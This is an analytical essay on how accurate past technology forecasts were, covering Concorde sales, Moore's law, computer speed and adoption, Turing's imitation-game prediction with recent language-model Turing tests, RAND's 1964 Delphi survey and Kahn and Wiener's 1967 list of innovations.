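A passenger who paid a 25% surcharge on a $200 ticket to save 3.5 hours would have to value an hour at about $14, when American factory workers earned less than $3 an hour. In practice, a Concorde ticket cost about 20% more than first class. If first class cost twice the ordinary fare, an ordinary passenger would have to pay $280 extra, or $80 for each hour saved. Concorde could attract people who already flew first class, but there were too few of them to fill hundreds of aircraft.

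Airlines could also get more out of an aircraft by buying a bigger one. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a 1980 Office of Technology Assessment report to Congress, measures productivity by multiplying seats by cruising speed. Concorde, with 100 seats at 1,350 miles per hour, produces 135,000 seat-miles an hour. A 747, with 370 seats at 560 miles per hour, produces about 207,000. The comparison favors Concorde because it ignores the time both aircraft spend on the ground. Boeing had designed the 747 so that it could carry freight once supersonic aircraft took over the passengers. The office expected subsonic jets to dominate long-distance travel for at least the rest of the century, which they did.

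### Who doubted the forecasts

Several people saw the problem in the 1960s. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes a Pentagon task force, led by the economist Stephen Enke, that studied in August 1965 what would happen if sonic booms restricted the routes. The task force expected only about 100 sales of the American aircraft by 1985, with Concorde taking about a quarter of those, and warned that cheaper fares on ordinary jets would hurt the American aircraft more than Concorde. Its forecast for the American aircraft was still too high, but much closer than the FAA's 1,200.

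The director of the CIA, John McCone, advised colleagues in 1965 to be very skeptical of British and French forecasts. Two years later the CIA called the sales manager's estimates too optimistic, especially if Concorde could fly supersonically only over water. It noted that the airlines' options didn't commit them to buy, and that engine and maintenance problems could delay full service by two years or more beyond 1971. It also said that both partners had simply assumed the public would accept the sonic booms. The president of TWA, Charles Tillinghast, correctly told a White House committee in December 1966 that Concorde had "lousy seat-mile economics" but that "it will fly, it will fly well".

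Many of these sceptics were more hopeful about the American project. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, dismissed the threat from Concorde and predicted that the American aircraft would be "far more successful commercially". This fits the planning fallacy, since officials noticed weaknesses in a foreign project that they underrated in their own. But when Enke visited London in January 1966, he found officials there in a mood of "fatalistic hopelessness" about their own project, expecting to lose money. The CIA thought Britain was staying in mainly because leaving would hurt its chances of joining the European Economic Community.

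### Supersonic flight in 2026

Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and as of December 2026 no supersonic airliner carries passengers. On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing its ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise limit. The proposed standards are interim, and an executive order requires the agency to complete final standards by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*).

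NASA is testing the X-59, an aircraft whose long, thin shape should keep its shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground hear a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). Powers and Power had already described a low-boom design in the 1960s, but it had too much drag to make a good airliner. In 2016 the Mercatus Center reported that NASA's aircraft might fly as soon as 2020, but it first flew in October 2025. The X-59 carries one pilot and no passengers, so its flights can't show whether a quiet airliner would make money.

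The American company Boom Supersonic is developing an airliner called Overture. It would fly from New York to London in three hours and 40 minutes (Funk, 2026, *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America*), slightly slower than Concorde. Lifting the ban on supersonic flights over the United States would open routes across the country, but it would make little difference to the New York to London route, which is almost entirely over water.

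## Forecasts of computing hardware

Forecasters overestimated sales of supersonic airliners by a factor of at least 25. Computers, by contrast, have a reputation for exceeding expectations. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) gave the usual version of this claim, based on the forecasts of Gordon Bell, who had run research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment. His forecasts about software, such as speech recognition, had tended to be too optimistic, while his hardware forecasts had usually been conservative.

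Bell's own example supports only part of the claim. In 1975 he forecast that a shared computer with eight megabytes of memory, which then cost $1 million, would sell for $8,000 in 1997, and a small single-user machine for $100. Both prices were accurate, but he did not foresee sales of 100 million personal computers a year. A forecaster could be right about one aspect of hardware and far too low about another, so it helps to look separately at the number of components on a chip, the price and speed of computers, and the number in use.

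### Components per chip

Gordon Moore, the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, made the best-known hardware forecast in April 1965. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a chip should have if each component is to be as cheap as possible. Adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. But a chip with too many components is more likely to have a fault. In a simple model, a chip costs $C$ to make and each component has a small chance $p$ of being faulty, which ruins the chip. The cost per working component is then

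$$c(n) = \frac{C}{n(1-p)^n}$$

which is lowest when $n$ is about $1/p$. Moore put the cheapest size in 1965 at 50 components, which in this model means one fault in every 50. He expected it to reach 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, which showed the number of components doubling every year. At that rate, a single transistor in 1959 would become $2^{16}$, or 65,536, components by 1975. He called the rate "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term, but saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years.

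Moore also checked that such a chip was physically possible. Manufacturers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. He thought making them reliably needed only engineering effort, not fundamental research. George Low's committee had said much the same about landing on the Moon.

Ten years later, in a speech published as Moore (1975), *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, he reported that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year. His data point for 1975 was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. He attributed the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 to three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these gave a factor of 640, and he attributed the remaining factor of about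 100 to cleverer design. He thought design could contribute only another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

The Computer History Museum is a little generous in counting the 1965 forecast as fulfilled. Moore had forecast the cheapest size of chip, but his data point for 1975 came from a specialised memory chip with an unusually dense design. On Bell and Gray's dates, the standard memory chips introduced that year held 4,096 bits, or only about 8,000 components at one transistor and one capacitor per bit. Standard memory chips passed the predicted 65,000 components around 1980, which would give the forecast a lateness ratio of 1.5.

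Moore's revised rate of 1975, a doubling every two years, was too cautious. Standard memory chips grew from 16 kilobits in 1978 to 64 megabits in 1996, a factor of 4,096, or a doubling every 18 months. His revised rate would have given a factor of only 512. His 1965 rate, a doubling every year, was too optimistic for this period and would have given a factor of 262,144, though he had claimed it for only ten years.

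Chipmakers also treated the forecast as a target and organised their work around keeping up with it, which is why the museum calls it a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Its success, like that of Kennedy's deadline, is therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it might seem. But having a target didn't guarantee success. The American semiconductor industry's 1994 roadmap called for eight-gigabyte memory chips in 2010, but the largest chips that year held about half a gigabyte.

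### Price and speed

Price forecasts were fairly accurate. Bell's forecast of an $8,000 computer implied that prices would fall by about 20% a year for 22 years, and they did. In 1965 Moore expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth within five years, a rate that would reduce it a thousandfold in 15 years. In 1975 he reported that costs had fallen several thousandfold since the first integrated circuits, so his forecast was, if anything, slightly too cautious.

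Forecasts of computer speed could be too high. In November 1965 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, gave its trustees a talk about the next two decades, published as *Future Computer Technology and Its Impact* (Ware 1966). He showed charts by his colleague Paul Armer in which computers had become 200 times faster since 1955. Ware expected another factor of about 200 by 1975, to a billion operations a second. The fastest computer of 1976, the Cray-1, had a peak of about 160 million. Supercomputers passed a billion around 1985, 20 years after the talk instead of 10, which gives a lateness ratio of 2.0.

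Ware was much further off about how people would use this computing power. He thought that by the mid-1980s scientists would have used computers to learn how to control the weather, though they might lack the energy to do it. If they succeeded, "Weather Central" might publish an annual schedule of rain and snow. Ware said he was describing what computers could make possible rather than making predictions, so it would be unfair to score this strictly. Still, six decades later, scientists don't have the knowledge he expected them to gain within two decades.

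### The number of machines

There is no good evidence that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. The quotation is often used to argue that experts underestimated computers. TechRadar's *7 tech predictions that were way off the mark* notes that computer historians dispute it, though some experts did express similar views into the early 1950s.

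Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho (2004) reviewed the published record from the mid-1940s to 1964 to see whether experts had missed the computer's potential. According to the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, they found a pessimistic phase in the 1940s, a wildly optimistic one in the 1950s and a realistic one from 1958. They concluded that experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives only before 1950. After that, both expectations and sales soared.

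This weakens the claim that computer forecasters were unusually cautious. Computer forecasters in the 1950s seem to have been about as enthusiastic as the people who forecast nuclear ships and supersonic airliners, but customers bought the computers. Sir George Edwards's judgement about Concorde would also look good now if airlines had wanted 1,500 of them.

Some later forecasts were real underestimates, however. The American electronics company RCA, which then made computers, supposedly predicted in 1968 that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. The figure comes from later retellings that don't identify an RCA document, so the exact wording is uncertain. Americans had about 45 million computers by 1989. Hypertextbook's *Number of Personal Computers in the US*, a compilation from reference books, gives about 2 million personal computers for 1983 and 168.6 million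 for 2000. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of more than 700. The country passed 220,000 computers by 1983 at the latest, so the forecast's lateness ratio is less than 0.5.

RCA's staff had considered home use by April 1968, when William Enders of RCA Laboratories sent senior colleagues a proposal for a "Home Information System", according to Hagley's *Imagining the Internet in 1968* (2015). But many people at the time expected homes and offices to share large computers. In *The Computer in Your Future*, Ware (1967) compared computing power to telephone service, and Moore wrote of home computers "or at least terminals connected to a central computer". Anyone who expected this could forecast that there would be few computers but that nearly everybody would use one. If RCA's forecasters thought this way, they were more wrong about the kind of machine people would use than about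 the demand for computing.

Other forecasts of home computing were too high. In his 1965 talk, Ware foresaw a console or small machine in most homes by about 1984. In 1984, only 8% of American households had a computer, and only 53% of the adults who owned one used it. About 60% of households had one in 2000, which gives Ware a lateness ratio of about 1.8. According to an essay on the website Fourmilab, all the major companies bet on computers spreading to every home, but sales faltered after an initial burst. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the opposite example of Ken Olsen, the head of Digital Equipment, who doubted that people needed computers at home. Bell worked for the same company, so his accurate price forecasts evidently didn't settle the question of how many people would buy computers.

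### Turing's forecast for 2000

Alan Turing made a hardware forecast and an AI forecast in one sentence of his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about $10^9$ bits of memory to do well at the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

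Turing's memory forecast was very accurate for ordinary personal computers. The Manchester computer he used stored about 165,000 bits, so he was expecting a 6,000-fold increase, or a doubling every four years. A typical PC in 2000 had around 128 megabytes of main memory, which is $1.07 \times 10^9$ bits. But Turing was writing about what would be possible, and the largest computers reached his figure much earlier. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 could hold about 17 billion bits. Judged by the largest computers, his forecast was too cautious, with a lateness ratio of 0.7 or less.

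No program in 2000 conversed as well as Turing had predicted. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, never awarded its silver medal, which required fooling half the judges. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after it fooled 10 of 30 judges. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the organisers mistook Turing's prediction for a pass mark. That criticism of the announcement is fair, but it doesn't affect how the prediction is scored. A better reason to doubt the result is that Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges an excuse for its mistakes. If the result counts, the lateness ratio is 1.3.

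The experiments of 2025 were far more convincing. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) instructed AI systems to adopt a particular persona and had people question a system and a person at the same time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMA-3.1-405B 56% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. They were therefore right about GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time, well below the 70% in Turing's forecast. Systems without a persona did much worse, but Turing's forecast allowed any programming. If the forecast was fulfilled in 2025, the ratio is 1.5.

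The interrogators had only five minutes to divide between two conversations. Turing's instructions for the game set no time limit, and neither did Temtsin and colleagues, who tried to follow those instructions closely. In their experiment, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, after an average of about 14 minutes. When they ran Turing's original version of the game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, the interrogators were right only 43% of the time. Turing had suggested comparing the machine's success with the man's, and by that standard GPT-4-Turbo failed badly.

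Time probably wasn't the main reason, because game length did not significantly affect whether the interrogator was right. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model than GPT-4.5 and had instructions to use formal language. When Jones and Bergen extended their games to 15 minutes, interrogators were right about GPT-5 only 41% of the time.

A Finnish experiment in May 2026 had no time limit and used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to spot the machine easily, since AI systems have learned from much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many took slang as a sign of a human. Judges relied on colloquial Finnish in 23 rounds and were right in only two of them, because the slang usually came from the machine. The sample was small, and the researchers had the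 model match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue.

Turing expected the harder, unrestricted test to take much longer than the five-minute game. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed, as Temtsin and colleagues report. If the Finnish result is good enough to count as a pass, that forecast was too cautious, with a ratio of about 0.7, whereas his forecast for the five-minute game was too optimistic.

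### Fast hardware and late AI

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Turing 1950: memory of $10^9$ bits by 2000 | By 1985 in the largest computers, about 2000 in ordinary ones | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Turing 1950: five-minute imitation game by 2000 | 2014 or 2025 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Moore 1965: 65,000 components by 1975 | 1975, or about 1980 in standard memory | 1.0 to 1.5 |
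| Ware 1965: a billion operations a second by 1975 | About 1985 | 2.0 |
| Ware 1965: computers in most homes by 1984 | About 2000 | 1.8 |
| RCA 1968: 220,000 American computers by 2000 | By 1983 | Less than 0.5 |
| Bell 1975: an $8,000 computer in 1997 | Correct | 1.0 |

Slow progress in hardware doesn't explain why the AI pioneers missed their dates. Computers improved about as fast as the experts of the 1960s expected, and Herbert Simon's ten-year forecasts failed during a decade in which machines became roughly 200 times faster. Combinatorial explosion limited the benefit of this extra speed. For example, a 200-fold increase lets a chess program look only about a move and a half further ahead.

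One could argue that hardware mattered enormously and that the pioneers underestimated how much they needed. Turing's forecast supports this, because he predicted the size of computer memory in 2000 well but badly misjudged the size of the task. LLaMA-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$ bits, or 6,500 times the memory he allowed. A smaller system might manage the same conversation, but probably nobody could have built one for the computers of 2000.

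Turing thought programming would be the main difficulty. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate of about 1,000 digits a day could write a program of the necessary size in fifty years. Hoping for a quicker method, he suggested building a machine that could learn as a child does. Today's systems do learn from examples, but they depend on learning methods and large computers that researchers in 1957 did not have. Faster machines alone would probably have produced a chess champion sooner, but they would have done much less for the Georgetown translation program, which had only six rules.

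Turing, Bell and Ware each forecast both hardware and what it would do. Turing and Bell were accurate or cautious about hardware but predicted conversation or speech recognition too early, so general optimism can't fully explain their errors. Ware fits this pattern less well because his forecast of computer speed was also too early. Among the innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast in 1967, those in computing also did unusually well. Moore could count the components on a chip and extrapolate the trend, but AI forecasters had no comparable trend and didn't know what point on one would correspond to human-level AI.

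## RAND's 1964 survey of experts across several technologies

In 1963 Ware's employer, the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, began asking a group of experts about automation, fusion and space travel together. Gordon and Helmer (1964) published the results in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. Turing, Bell and Ware made forecasts about computers but did not predict when fusion power or a Moon base would arrive.

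The survey is the fairest single comparison between AI and other technologies of the period, because the experts gave their dates in the same months and by the same procedure. They weren't speaking at a banquet or to a funding agency, and no journalist chose which answers to print. However, the forecasts for each technology came mostly from different people.

### How the survey worked

RAND used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Its researchers distrusted meetings, where the most forceful speaker may prevail and people dislike abandoning opinions they have stated in front of colleagues. Gordon (2016) reports in *The Delphi Method* that RAND had also studied how to combine horse-racing experts' tips, which anyone could check within a day.

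The researchers approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Engineers and physical scientists were the largest groups, but a dozen respondents were economists, and those from outside RAND included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The researchers divided the respondents into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. The panel on scientific breakthroughs covered fusion power.

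Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first round, members of the science panel listed inventions they thought the world needed and could produce within 50 years, which gave 49 items. In the second, each person divided 100% probability for each item among a series of periods, including "never". The researchers used these answers to calculate the year by which that person gave the item a 50% chance of having happened. They reported the median of these years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarter of the answers. In the last two rounds, people who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons, and everyone could revise their dates.

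The quartiles therefore measure disagreement within a panel. If twenty people all picked 1990 as the even-odds year, the quartiles would all be 1990, even if each person was very unsure.

The researchers substantially revised one of the automation panel's questions between rounds. In the second round, the panel estimated when "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth" would happen, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The researchers then replaced this with a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median answer was 1995. In the final round, they explained that "comprehend" meant only responding to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. A minority expected the machine sooner because they thought general pattern recognition would be solved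 within 20 years.

In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) later described these forecasts as answers to a single question. He wrote that the median had moved to a much earlier date, presumably because of "convincing arguments". But the median moved by only five years once the panel was estimating a date for the IQ test, so most of the change probably came from replacing the question.

### The dates and the outcomes

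Gordon and Helmer listed each panel's items in order of median date, but their text gives exact years for only some of them. For the others, the table gives a range for the median, based on the nearest dated items in the same list and on the report's summaries of the world in 1984 and 2000. Quartiles are in brackets where the text gives them. All intervals run from 1964.

| Item and panel | Median (quartiles) | Position in December 2026 | Years late | Lateness ratio |
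|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language translators (science) | 1971 to 1975 | Rough versions in use by 1970 | 1 to 5 early | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Translator with correct grammar (automation) | 1974 to 1979 | About 2016 | 37 to 42 | 3.5 to 5.2 |
| Automated legal search (automation) | 1974 to 1979 | 1973 | 1 to 6 early | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Widespread robot servants (automation) | 1979 to 1990 | Not yet, apart from simple cleaners | At least 36 | At least 2.4 |
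| Machine with an IQ above 150 (automation) | 1990 (1984 to 2000) | Between 2023 and 2026 | 33 to 36 | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| Newspapers sent electronically to the home (automation) | 2000 to 2010 | Mid-1990s | 5 to 15 early | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Brain-computer link that extends intelligence (automation) | 2010 (1985 to 2600) | Not yet | At least 16 | At least 1.3 |
| The same (science) | 2020 (1990 to never) | Not yet | At least 6 | At least 1.1 |
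| Controlled thermonuclear power (science) | 1986 (1980 to 2000) | Not yet | At least 40 | At least 2.8 |
| Global satellite communications (space) | 1968 (1967 to 1970) | 1969 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Crewed Moon landing (space) | 1968 to 1970 | 1969 | Within 1 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Nuclear rocket propulsion (space) | 1970 to 1984 | Not yet flown | At least 42 | At least 3.1 |
| Permanent Moon base (space) | 1970 to 1984 | Not yet | At least 42 | At least 3.1 |
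| Probes out of the solar system (space) | 1985 to 1990 | 1983 | 2 to 7 early | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Crewed Mars landing (space) | 1985 to 1990 | Not yet | At least 36 | At least 2.4 |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon (space) | 1990 (1980 to 2020) | Not yet | At least 36 | At least 2.4 |

The US Air Force began using a program called Systran to translate Russian in 1970, but its English was clumsy. Machines produced reliably grammatical translations only after Google and others adopted neural networks around 2016. Lexis, a computer service for searching American law, opened in 1973. In 1983 the Pioneer 10 probe passed the orbit of Neptune, then the outermost planet.

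The IQ machine has no exact arrival date. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard test and estimated its IQ at 155, but AI systems took longer to do well on questions with diagrams. The choice of year hardly affects the ratio.

### Did automation run later than fusion and space?

On these figures, the forecast for the IQ machine did no worse than the forecasts for other technologies. The panels dated at least five of these items to between 1985 and 1990. The probe out of the solar system came early, but fusion power, a Mars landing, making propellant on the Moon and the IQ machine were all at least 33 years late. Of those four, only the IQ machine has happened. Its forecast also does no worse on the more cautious answers. Measured from the upper quartile of 2000, fusion would score at least 1.7 and the IQ machine 1.6 to 1.7.

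Helmer had more faith in space travel. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) called a permanent Moon colony and automated translation by 2000 "virtually certain", and he thought people would "almost certainly" have landed on Mars by then. He was a little less sure of economically competitive fusion power and of highly intelligent machines that would work with scientists and engineers. Of these five, only automated translation and the intelligent machines exist in 2026.

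But the answer depends heavily on wording. An IQ test predicts how well people do other intellectual work, because people who are good at its puzzles tend to be good at much else. A machine can be good at the puzzles alone, as Deep Blue was good only at chess. If the researchers had kept "the most significant intelligence on earth", the table would have a much later forecast for an event that hasn't happened. The effect of wording is even clearer for translation. The machines came earlier than forecast if the words "correct grammar" are left out, but with those words included, translation has the highest ratio of any item that has happened.

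The wording also matters for the space items. If running a nuclear rocket engine on the ground counts, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission had done this by the 1960s, so that forecast was not late.

The choice of items matters as much. Legal search and electronic newspapers were on the automation panel's list, and both arrived early, but neither needs a machine that understands anything. The panel looks fairly accurate if they count as AI, but badly wrong if only the robots, the IQ machine and the grammatical translator do. Similarly, the space panel did well on satellites and probes but badly on nearly everything that involved sending people after the first Moon landing. Automation still doesn't look worse when only the hardest items in each field are compared, because the robots and the IQ machine score about the same as the Mars landing.

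The delays had different causes. Nobody could have built the IQ machine in 1990 at any price, whereas the Moon base depended largely on budgets that governments never provided. Only the weapons panel gave two dates for each item, one for normal conditions and one for a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, its members thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait. The space panel gave a single date without naming a budget, so it is impossible to separate its members' errors about engineering from their errors about politics.

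### Two panels on the same questions

The science and automation panels both forecast dates for machine translation and brain-computer links. If automation specialists were unusually optimistic about their own field, they should have given earlier dates for both. Their date for the brain-computer link was ten years earlier than the science panel's (2010 against 2020). Their date for translation was probably a few years later, although they were forecasting a harder version that required correct grammar.

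A gap of ten years between medians is weak evidence either way, because a quarter of the automation panel's dates for the brain-computer link fell before 1985 and another quarter after 2600. The panels also weren't independent, since everyone received all six sets of questionnaires and some people volunteered answers for panels other than their own.

The automation panel may also have included few people who were trying to build intelligent machines. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy are missing from the published list of participants, though it includes only the outsiders who agreed to be named. If the panelists were mostly people with a general knowledge of computers, their date of 1990 suggests that optimism about AI in 1964 extended well beyond the field's founders.

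Both panels were right to expect a long wait for the brain-computer link. Implants now let some paralysed people control a computer, but nobody uses one to become more intelligent.

### Near dates and confidence

The space panel agreed closely about the next 15 years. Its quartiles for global satellite communications were three years apart, from 1967 to 1970. The science panel expected a cheap and simple contraceptive at about the same time, but its quartiles were 13 years apart. Gordon and Helmer attributed the space panel's agreement to the "rather firm timetable" that space specialists expected to keep. NASA was already building the Apollo spacecraft and had a public deadline, so the panel's accurate date for the Moon landing mostly reflects knowledge of a funded plan. There was no such plan for the Moon base or the Mars landing, and the panel's dates for both were far too early.

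For events further off, the panels disagreed in a regular way. If the median date was $x$ years ahead, the quartiles were on average about

$$\tfrac{2}{3}x \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{5}{3}x$$

years ahead. An event with a median of 2000 would typically have quartiles of 1988 and 2024. The range for fusion, from 1980 to 2000, fits this almost exactly.

The science, automation and space panels also gave years by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened. The 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, so an event that happened in its 90% year would typically have a lateness ratio of 1.8. At that ratio, the science panel would have been 90% sure of fusion power by about 2004. If the panels had been well calibrated, roughly nine events in ten would have happened by their 90% years. Of the thirteen forecasts in the table with medians of 1990 or earlier, only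 five came true in time.

The proportion for the whole survey would probably be higher, because the table includes many of the well-known failures. But it would have to be much higher to reach nine in ten, and the table shows overconfidence about automation, fusion and space alike.

### Criticism of the Delphi method

Ten years later, RAND published a severe attack on its own method in *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and objected that they used vague questions, had no consistent definition of an expert and accepted snap judgements on complicated issues. He also thought that the feedback between rounds produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's. He advised companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it experimentally.

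Several of these criticisms apply to the 1964 survey. Its panels were small, averaging 14.5 completed questionnaires per panel in each round, and their membership kept changing. About 26 people answered at least one of the automation questionnaires, but only four answered all four. In the science panel, only three out of 36 did. The panels did come to agree more closely, with the final quartile range typically five eighths as wide as the first. But changes in membership or in the wording of the questions may explain some of this.

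Gordon and Helmer admitted most of this. They wrote that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the date of something that would happen gradually. One participant complained that people who agreed on every aspect of technology could still give dates at opposite ends of the range because they read the question differently. The item on "widespread" robot servants, for example, covered refuse collection, housework and the inspection of sewers.

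Their main defence was that the same objections apply even more strongly to the alternatives, since planners have to rely on somebody's intuition about the distant future, and a single expert or a committee is no less vague or biased. This is a good reply to someone choosing how to plan, but it doesn't show that the dates are reliable. Gordon later added that Delphi results aren't meant to be statistically significant and represent only the views of the particular panel. If so, one can't treat 1990 as the view of computer experts in general. Sackman also overreached, because he said he had not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable.

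Researchers at RAND tested the method on questions with checkable answers. According to Helmer, twenty business professors in Los Angeles forecast ten economic indicators in November 1965, for the end of that year and for 1966. The median forecast of those who rated themselves most competent on an indicator was more accurate than the whole group's median about two-thirds of the time. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported a larger set of experiments from 1968. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave short-range prediction questions to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates. Agreement within a group was a better guide to accuracy for these predictions than for facts the researchers could look up.

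These findings are little guide to the accuracy of forecasts 20 or 30 years ahead. In the 1964 survey, the experts agreed closely about satellites and were accurate, but the automation panel also agreed fairly closely about the IQ machine and was wrong by more than 30 years. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied a later review of the method, notes that there are few validation studies and that these often leave out relevant conditions. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a follow-up with contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned.

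### Later accounts of the survey

In what he called a cursory review of the 1964 forecasts, Gordon listed 13 that were on target and five "big misses". The misses included fusion power and the Mars landing, and the successes included automated translation, organ transplants and X-ray lasers. The X-ray laser is a real success, because the science panel expected it between 1983 and 1986 and physicists demonstrated one in 1984. But Gordon counted translation as a success without considering how good the translations had to be. Apart from translation, his list omits the automation panel's forecasts, so it can't be used to compare AI with other fields.

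RAND's own retrospective, Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), was more lenient about dates. It counted forecasts as true if they had happened by 2020, citing the elimination of some jobs by robotics as an example. The automation panel had more specifically expected the automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the then-current workforce by the late 1970s. Bauman was right that the population forecast was far too low, since it expected 8 billion people by 2100 and 7.8 billion were already alive in 2020. Most of the survey's other misses erred in the opposite direction.

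She also wrote that one panellist had predicted controlling gravity and lifting enemy troops off the ground. But at least half of the science panel expected some control of gravity by 2100, and Gordon and Helmer themselves suggested lifting troops as a possible military use.

Other accounts made the forecasters look bolder or more united than they were. Time's *The Futurists* reported that "82 scientists agreed" on a Moon base and a Mars landing by 2000, but only the space panel had dated these events, and no more than 18 people on it answered in any round. DesignTAXI's *Past Predictions For 2020 Are Nowhere Near Reality So Far* reprinted a claim that the experts had predicted a military force on the Moon for 1999. In fact, 1999 was the lower quartile of the panel's answers, and the median was "never".

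## The hundred innovations of The Year 2000, published in 1967

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, published three years after RAND's survey, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. The book brought together five years of the institute's work. RAND's forecasts for AI, fusion and space came mostly from different people, but Kahn and Wiener set the same deadline for every technology on their list.

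### The list

Kahn and Wiener published an early version of the list in the summer of 1967 in *Toward the Year 2000*, a special issue of Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They wrote that innovation would "almost certainly occur" in the areas listed. They thought most people would welcome the first 25 items, such as better weather forecasts and new materials, but expected argument over the next 25, which included weather control and mining with nuclear explosives. They added the last 50 partly to show that anyone could produce such a list "fairly easily".

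Kahn and Wiener thanked four people for suggesting items for the list. One was Robert Prehoda, who had helped to freeze the first cryonics patient in January 1967, which may explain why human hibernation appears twice. The New Zealand Press Association's newspaper article *Year 2000* picked out a pocket telephone, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Only the first two came into use.

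Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of the hundred innovations one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely to appear before 2000, and usually long before. They added that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Few forecasters of the period came as close to stating how many of their predictions they expected to come true.

### How many came true

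In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each of the 100 innovations on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 meant a good one that had come true. A 3 meant the innovation might still happen, a 4 meant the prediction was wrong, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

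The judges gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. All four extended something that already existed in 1967. They gave their worst grades to hibernation for hours or days, hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for excavation and other uses, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles. The hibernation forecasts were capability errors, since nobody knows how to do it safely, while the nuclear excavation forecast was a deployment error.

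The pass mark was odd, because the scale combined whether something had happened with how impressive the prediction was. If seven judges gave an item a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was

$$\frac{7 \times 2 + 3}{8} = 2.125$$

and the item failed, although seven of the eight thought it had come true. If four judges gave a 1 and four gave a 3, the average was exactly 2 and the item passed, although half of them thought it hadn't happened. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that averaging such grades is technically improper but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

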